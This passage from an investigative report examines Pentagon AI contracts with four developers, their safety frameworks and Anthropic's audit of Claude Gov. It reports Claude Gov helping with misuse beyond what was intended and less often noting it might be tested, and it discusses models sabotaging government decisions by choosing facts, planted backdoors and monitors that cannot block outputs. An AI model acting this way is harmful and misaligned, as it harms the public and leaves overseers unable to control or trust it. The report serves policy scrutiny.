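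Warren later looked beyond xAI, writing to Hegseth on 23 March about Anthropic's designation and on 2 July about the department's AI contracts. In the July letter, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that the department regularly acquires huge commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. An "all lawful uses" term could let the department analyse such data with a language model.

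The only known response is a public statement, apparently from the Pentagon, that the games and entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy quoted after the March letter. It said the department was "excited to have xAI" on board and looked forward to adding Grok to GenAI.mil. The quoted part did not answer Warren's questions. The department may have replied privately, but no copy of the xAI agreement has become public through Congress.

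A letter from one senator has no legal force, but a committee can issue a subpoena, and Congress can require disclosure by law. Such a rule would usually go in the annual defence authorization act, which sets military policy. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that the Senate had advanced a version for fiscal 2026 with provisions on AI. If that act or any other now requires the Pentagon to publish agreements like these four, the rule has had no visible effect, because The Intercept still had to sue for them. The Pentagon must already notify the defence committees of its largest prototype agreements, but this would not help the public much because the notice goes only to Congress.

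### What is known about each term

The table combines the 2025 agreements with their later versions for classified networks. "Partly redacted" means the government released some of the text. "Described by a party" means a company or official has explained the term without releasing its wording.

| Term | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Published: ceiling and initial sum | Published: ceiling and initial sum | Published: ceiling and initial sum | Published: ceiling and initial sum |
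| Tasks | Partly redacted | Partly redacted | Partly redacted | Partly redacted |
| Limits on use | Published in part, by OpenAI | Unknown, apart from a press report | Described by a party | Described by a party: an official confirmed "all lawful uses" |
| Oversight | Section heading released, all text redacted | Unknown, apart from a press report that Google has no veto | Unknown | Unknown |
| Changes to models and safeguards | Described by a party: OpenAI says it controls its safeguards | Unknown, apart from a press report that Google must help change settings | Described by a party, in court, for Claude supplied through contractors | Unknown |
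| Incident reporting | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Even the row on price is incomplete, because all four contracts are fixed-amount agreements and the public notices do not show what a company must deliver before each payment.

The most worrying gap is incident reporting. If a model wrongly identified a school as a weapons store and an analyst caught the error, a good reporting rule would require the command to record the mistake, tell the developer enough to fix the model, and warn other commands that use it. Such rules are not unusual; GSA's draft clause of March 2026, for example, gave vendors seven days to report weakened guardrails. The Pentagon agreements may include a similar rule, perhaps in OpenAI's redacted oversight section, but nothing released so far shows one.

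### Could the Pentagon release more?

Both of the government's grounds for secrecy are reasonable for some of the text. A detailed list of deliverables could help an adversary identify which military tasks depend on AI and where an attack on the software would do the most damage. The four companies are also rivals, and one could use another's technical plans or prices to win the next contract.

Corporate confidentiality is a much weaker reason to withhold any clause that all four agreements share. Each company already has that wording in its own contract, so releasing the clause would tell these competitors nothing new.

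Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, argues that the rules for military AI increasingly come from contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies rather than from laws or regulations, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). She doubts that this "regulation by contract" is a good way to govern surveillance or autonomous weapons. The practice is also a reason to disclose the contracts. Congress debates laws in public and agencies normally publish regulations, but when the rules are in a contract, redactions can keep the public from seeing them.

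Outside scrutiny also matters more when the military does less checking of its own. Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon had sharply cut back its testing of major weapons and its assessment of risks to civilians, and that its inventories of AI systems are secret. Soon after the awards, Heidy Khlaaf said in an interview on the AI Now Institute's website that the department had halved its office for operational testing, and that proper testing usually takes longer than the schedule of the four contracts allowed.

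Vivian Dong of LASST told The Intercept that the public deserves to know "how and under what constraints" the department uses this technology. Dong did not say which redacted passages the government could safely release. The constraints are easier to disclose than the details of how the technology is used. OpenAI published some of its limits on use a day after signing, and the Pentagon agreed to further wording that the company made public within the same week. It is hard to see why rules on oversight should be more sensitive than those limits.

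The oversight section of OpenAI's agreement looks like the best candidate for release. It might cover who can suspend the system, who investigates a suspected breach and when the developer must be told. The government could publish such rules without naming a target, a network or an operation. If the section also contains sensitive details, FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from them. The technical safeguards are harder to release, because a description of how a filter detects forbidden requests could help someone get around it.

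Neither ground would justify keeping the agreements from Congress. Its defence committees routinely handle classified documents and could read the full text in private.

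## Did the companies tie these deals to their safety frameworks?

No public document shows that any of the four companies made its safety framework part of its Pentagon agreement. The closest known link is at Anthropic, whose framework made a company officer responsible for checking that major contracts were consistent with it. In February 2026, Anthropic also published a short safety assessment of Claude Gov, the version of Claude it builds for national security customers. It found that Claude Gov sometimes helped with apparent misuse that it had not meant to allow.

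### The frameworks at the time of the awards and now

| Company | Date of award | Framework at that date | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 June 2025 | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15 April 2025) | Preparedness Framework, still in use in August 2026 |
| Google | 14 July 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 (4 February 2025) | Version 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
| Anthropic | 14 July 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (14 May 2025) | Version 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
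| xAI | 14 July 2025 | Unclear. The Risk Management Framework is dated 20 August 2025. | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (30 June 2026) |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) published a second document in May to explain how its practices meet new rules in California and the European Union, but said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company applied the framework to Astra, then an upcoming model, and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities.

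Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, has updated its safety framework twice since the Pentagon award. Google's dates come from DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*, which lists every version.

Anthropic has changed its framework the most. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force at the award, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), states that the company cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its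 own.

The rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Hegseth gave Dario Amodei his ultimatum. There is no evidence that the two are connected. Anthropic said it made the change because if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

It is unclear what safety framework, if any, xAI had in force on the day of its award. Its Risk Management Framework is marked "last updated" in August 2025, five weeks after the award, so an earlier version may have existed (xAI, 2025). The August version covers malicious use and loss of control, and describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". xAI issued a renamed version on 31 December (xAI, 2025) and another in June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

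A Pentagon contract that held xAI to its own published safety standards would probably have required less than one that did the same for Anthropic. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. These grades cover more than the companies' safety frameworks.

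### What the companies cited when they announced the deals

Anthropic cited its safety testing and usage policies when it announced its award, but it did not name its Responsible Scaling Policy. It may well have meant the testing that the policy requires, but it did not specify which model it had tested or for what dangers.

Kelly, announcing Google's award, did not name the Frontier Safety Framework either. OpenAI cited its usage policies, and xAI did not mention safety testing.

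These omissions are weak evidence about the contracts, because a company selling software to a bank would not normally cite its safety framework either, but would still have to follow the framework.

Anthropic's terms for sales through the GSA are indirectly linked to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The terms bind agencies to Anthropic's usage policy and include a warranty about its model cards. Version 2.2 of the framework required Anthropic to enforce the usage policy and publish model cards as basic safeguards for every Claude model. But an agency could not use those clauses to enforce the rest of the framework, such as the thresholds for stronger safeguards.

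### Do the frameworks consider a government customer?

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework has no chapter on military customers, but three of its provisions could apply to one.

The first is a contract check by the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the framework. The officer had to review "major contracts", by which the policy means deployment partnerships, for consistency with the framework. An agreement worth up to $200 million would be hard to call minor, so the officer should have reviewed it before or around July 2025. No record of such a review is public. The latest version of the policy keeps this requirement.

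The other two provisions apply to models that need ASL-3 safeguards. ASL stands for "AI Safety Level", Anthropic's name for a set of protections, and ASL-3 is the stronger of the two sets it now uses. Anthropic could give "trusted users" a version with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, secure access, monitoring and logs, offered equivalent assurance. It also had to document how a model would meet the standard in a partner's computing environment, which might have different protections. Claude's deployment on a classified network, inside Palantir's software and on Amazon's cloud, seems to involve both trusted users and a partner's environment.

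Anthropic also treated governments as a possible source of danger. One threshold in version 2.2 concerns a model that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It covers a state that uses Claude to build such weapons, however it gets access, but not a customer that uses Claude to watch its own citizens or choose targets for conventional bombs.

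The 2026 policy mentions government deployment directly. One of its risk categories is a model that people rely on heavily, has access to sensitive systems, and could sabotage the organisation using it. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies and "down the line" in government. The policy also recommends that, once AI can automate much of the research in key fields, developers should show that it won't make any users, including those backed by "top-tier states", much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation is for the industry as a whole and does not include a promise about the Pentagon.

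Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February under the rewritten policy, addresses misuse of power by a state more clearly. It warns that an authoritarian regime with a large lead in AI could gain disruptive new powers to wage war and "surveil citizens". Anthropic's usage policy, which contains the ban on mass surveillance of Americans, covers the different case of an elected government that lawfully buys Claude.

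The other three frameworks classify risks mainly by what a model can do or how it behaves. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, summarises the version Google had when it received its award. That version set "critical capability levels" for misuse and for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developer did not intend. xAI's December 2025 framework has three groups of behaviour: how easily people can abuse the model, whether it tends towards behaviour such as deceiving users, and whether it has abilities with both harmless and dangerous uses. A framework organised this way could still contain a passage about government customers, but its main tests would not depend on that passage.

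Google's framework has one notable connection to military work, through the company's AI Principles. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is meant to keep deployment consistent with those principles. Google has dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance from them, so the framework no longer includes any such ban by reference.

### What Anthropic found when it tested Claude Gov

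Anthropic said in June 2025 that its Claude Gov models had gone through the same safety testing as every other Claude model. The first published results that can be compared with that statement take up about a page of the February 2026 Risk Report. They cover a newer model, so they do not show whether the 2025 statement was accurate.

By February the main Claude Gov model was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a little extra training to make it refuse less in classified settings. Anthropic had published an alignment assessment of Sonnet 4.5 but acknowledged that it had not previously published one for this variant. It now ran an automated audit in which another Claude model probed Claude Gov's behaviour. The set-up was somewhat simpler than the one used for Anthropic's newest public model, but the company did not think this weakened the test much.

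The audit produced four main results:

- Claude Gov was significantly more willing to help with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse. In some cases this went beyond the behaviour Anthropic had meant to change.
- Its scores for deception and sabotage changed little or not at all.
- It did slightly worse on many measures of character, but stayed within the range of earlier Claude models.
- It was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to remark that it might be in a test.

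The first result shows why assessing the public model is not enough. Suppose Anthropic wanted Claude Gov to translate and explain an extremist group's recruitment messages for intelligence analysts, which the public version might refuse to do. If training for that task also made the model more compliant in general, Claude Gov might write new recruitment messages for anyone who asked. A safety report on ordinary Sonnet 4.5 would still describe a model that refused. The same could happen with questions about a dangerous pathogen, which the framework clearly covers.

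Anthropic thought the extra compliance might matter for misuse but was not very relevant to sabotage, the subject of the chapter that discusses it. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves a gap because the report's chapter on known chemical and biological weapons, where misuse is the main concern, analyses Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 instead.

The chapter contains a general rule that a model derived from another has the same level of protection. Sonnet 4.5 is an ASL-3 model, so Claude Gov should be one too. For ordinary customers, ASL-3 includes filters that check conversations in real time and can stop a dangerous answer, but the California court found that Claude Gov's monitoring system cannot block anything. Anthropic allows exemptions from the filters for users it has vetted, and Pentagon staff with security clearances could plausibly qualify. Anthropic has not said publicly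 whether it used that exemption for Claude Gov or what replaced the filters.

### Anthropic's assumptions about government use

The Risk Report also considers what might happen if Claude tried to influence a government's decisions, for example by repeatedly choosing which facts reached senior officials. Apart from use inside AI companies, Anthropic judged that governments accounted for "a large majority of the remaining risk" of sabotage. It still considered the overall risk very low, mainly because it had found no sign that Claude had consistent goals that would lead to sabotage.

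Its second reason was that governments are slow to adopt new technology and would give Claude limited access. Monitoring was only a weak protection, because Anthropic sees much less of what happens on a customer's systems than on its own. The company also acknowledged that this made it harder to test under realistic conditions for a "backdoor", hidden behaviour that an adversary has planted in a model.

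Anthropic listed circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One was credible evidence that a major government where Claude is deployed relied on any language model so heavily that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions. A month later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command had used Claude to help identify targets in Iran. This does not prove heavy reliance, since officers may have checked every result. But few decisions have higher stakes than choosing targets, and the report is hard to reconcile with the idea that the government is cautious and gives the model only a small role.

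In its second Risk Report, from August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It is unclear whether Anthropic tested Claude Gov again for that report.

The current policy may not require Anthropic to cover Claude Gov in a Risk Report. These reports must cover "publicly deployed" models and the most dangerous models that the company uses internally. On a plain reading, Claude Gov is neither, because it is available only to customers in classified environments. Anthropic can include it voluntarily, but under the policy, including an extra model once does not oblige the company to do so again.

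Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar gap. The company expected to publish summaries of its evaluations when it deployed a model, but for limited deployments it would probably share the details with "a relevant U.S. Government entity" instead. With Claude Gov, one part of the government could have received safety information about a product another part had bought, while the public received none.

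### Safety reports on the other companies' government models

There is no known published safety assessment of a specifically military version of any OpenAI, Google or xAI model. How much this matters depends on how much each military version differs from the public one.

ChatGPT kept its standard guardrails on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, so OpenAI's public safety reports should describe its behavior there fairly well. The reports would be much less informative about the "mission models" with "minimal refusal rates" in the disputed contract document, if OpenAI ever built them.

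The Gemini models that the Pentagon added to the same platform in April 2026 are also public, so safety reports on them would describe the abilities of the models the military received. But Google and xAI reportedly removed some restrictions for the military, and testing the public versions could not show how well the remaining protections work after such changes.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on how the company detects, investigates and externally reports critical safety incidents. This would be difficult for an incident on a classified network, because OpenAI might not learn of it and might not be free to report it. The published contract clauses do not resolve this.

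### What the contract papers show

The Intercept does not mention a safety framework in its account of the 400 pages it obtained. In the closest provision, on risk forecasting, the companies agreed to advise the Pentagon about dangers from future models. The staff who run a company's framework tests would be well suited to that work, but advising the Pentagon about risks does not amount to promising that a model will have certain safeguards.

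The clauses OpenAI published in 2026 rely mostly on rules that bind the government, while the Preparedness Framework sets out what OpenAI itself will do.

The contracts may still contain a link to the companies' safety frameworks. The redacted oversight section of OpenAI's contract would be a natural place to mention safety testing, and the classified-network agreements with Google and xAI are not public. A company could also have given the Pentagon a confidential safety report even if its contract didn't require one.

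| Question | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the award announcement cite? | Usage policies | "Responsible" AI, but no framework | Safety testing and usage policies, but no framework | No safety testing |
| How does the framework treat government customers? | Classifies risk by capability; no specific rule identified | Classifies risk by capability; no specific rule identified | Requires review of major contracts; the 2026 version names government deployment as a later concern | Classifies risk by model behaviour; no specific rule identified |
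| Is there a published safety report on a government version? | None found | None found | Yes, about a page in February 2026 | None found |
| Does released contract text refer to the framework? | No link found | No link found | No link found | No link found |

### Do the frameworks already cover these deals?

A developer could reasonably reply that no special link is necessary. A framework measures a model's capabilities, and naming the Pentagon in it would not make that measurement more accurate. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon has that ability whether the user is a civilian or a military officer.

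Anthropic's testing rules support this defence. Under version 2.2, researchers had to test for dangerous abilities on models that had not been trained to refuse, because a criminal might get round the refusals or steal the model. So although Claude Gov refuses less often, it should not reveal dangerous knowledge that those tests missed. Its users are also much less worrying than the terrorists and criminals that the frameworks mainly address, because they have security clearances and the US government can consult weapons experts without a chatbot.

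Besides measuring a model's abilities, a framework sets the safeguards that a developer applies once the model is dangerous enough, such as refusals and real-time filters. Government versions change these safeguards. Claude Gov refuses fewer requests, and its monitoring system cannot serve as a real-time filter.

Customers may not be able to put the refusals back. For its own safety research, Anthropic also makes versions of its models that refuse almost nothing. In Anthropic's tests for the Risk Report, one of these rarely refused even when instructed to. It was also more tolerant of harmful behaviour when grading other models. This research model goes much further in removing refusals than Claude Gov, so the military version may follow such instructions better. Still, a commander could not safely assume that adding an instruction would restore a limit.

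Extra training can also add knowledge, and Anthropic planned to fine-tune prototypes on Defense Department data. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needed a full new assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last one tested. This meant either six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in efficiency. A short round of training on classified weapons research would meet neither test, yet it could give the model information that no public model has. The Responsible Scaling Officer could still order an assessment but did not have to.

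Even when a framework covers a model, a safeguard can also be missing from one of the less common ways people access it. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The platforms were part of Anthropic's own training work, and the company could inspect them far more easily than it could a classified military network.

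Finally, the frameworks address catastrophic risks. A model that misidentifies a target or helps with mass surveillance could do serious harm without crossing a threshold for biological weapons or hacking. Developers usually leave such harms to their usage policies, which "all lawful uses" terms override. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute identified the industry's move into military work as an emerging risk of current harm, alongside the future dangers that the frameworks address.

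The defence is therefore convincing about the tests for dangerous abilities but weak on everything that follows. The useful evidence for a government version is a new check of its behaviour and safeguards. Anthropic's February audit was a brief check of that kind, and the company's own results showed that it was needed.

Writing a safety framework into a contract would raise a problem because companies keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. If its 2025 agreement had referred to the framework "as updated", Anthropic's rewrite would have weakened its commitments without the Pentagon's consent, whereas a reference fixed to version 2.2 would have kept the stricter ones. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review on the newsletter site Substack, welcomes the latest update to Google's framework but criticises the framework's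 reliance on internal judgement and its limited accountability to outsiders. A contract that simply required Google to follow such a framework would leave Google to decide whether it had complied.

### What outside evaluators may examine

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access in late 2026. It is unclear whether this access covers models used in government.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy provides for outside experts to review the company's Risk Reports and publish their criticisms, but several conditions could limit that review. Anthropic must arrange a full review only when a report has significant redactions and covers models that can automate AI research, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request one at other times. The reviewers see almost everything in the report, but Anthropic may remove what the law forbids it to share, and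 the reviewers may not disclose national security matters. If a Risk Report leaves out Claude Gov, the review of that report won't cover it either.

An evaluator might make progress without access to classified files. If Anthropic were free to provide a copy of the model outside the classified network, an evaluator could repeat the February audit with ordinary prompts and measure how widely the model shows the extra compliance. The evaluator would need the Pentagon's permission to find out how the military's own instructions, data and filters affect the model.
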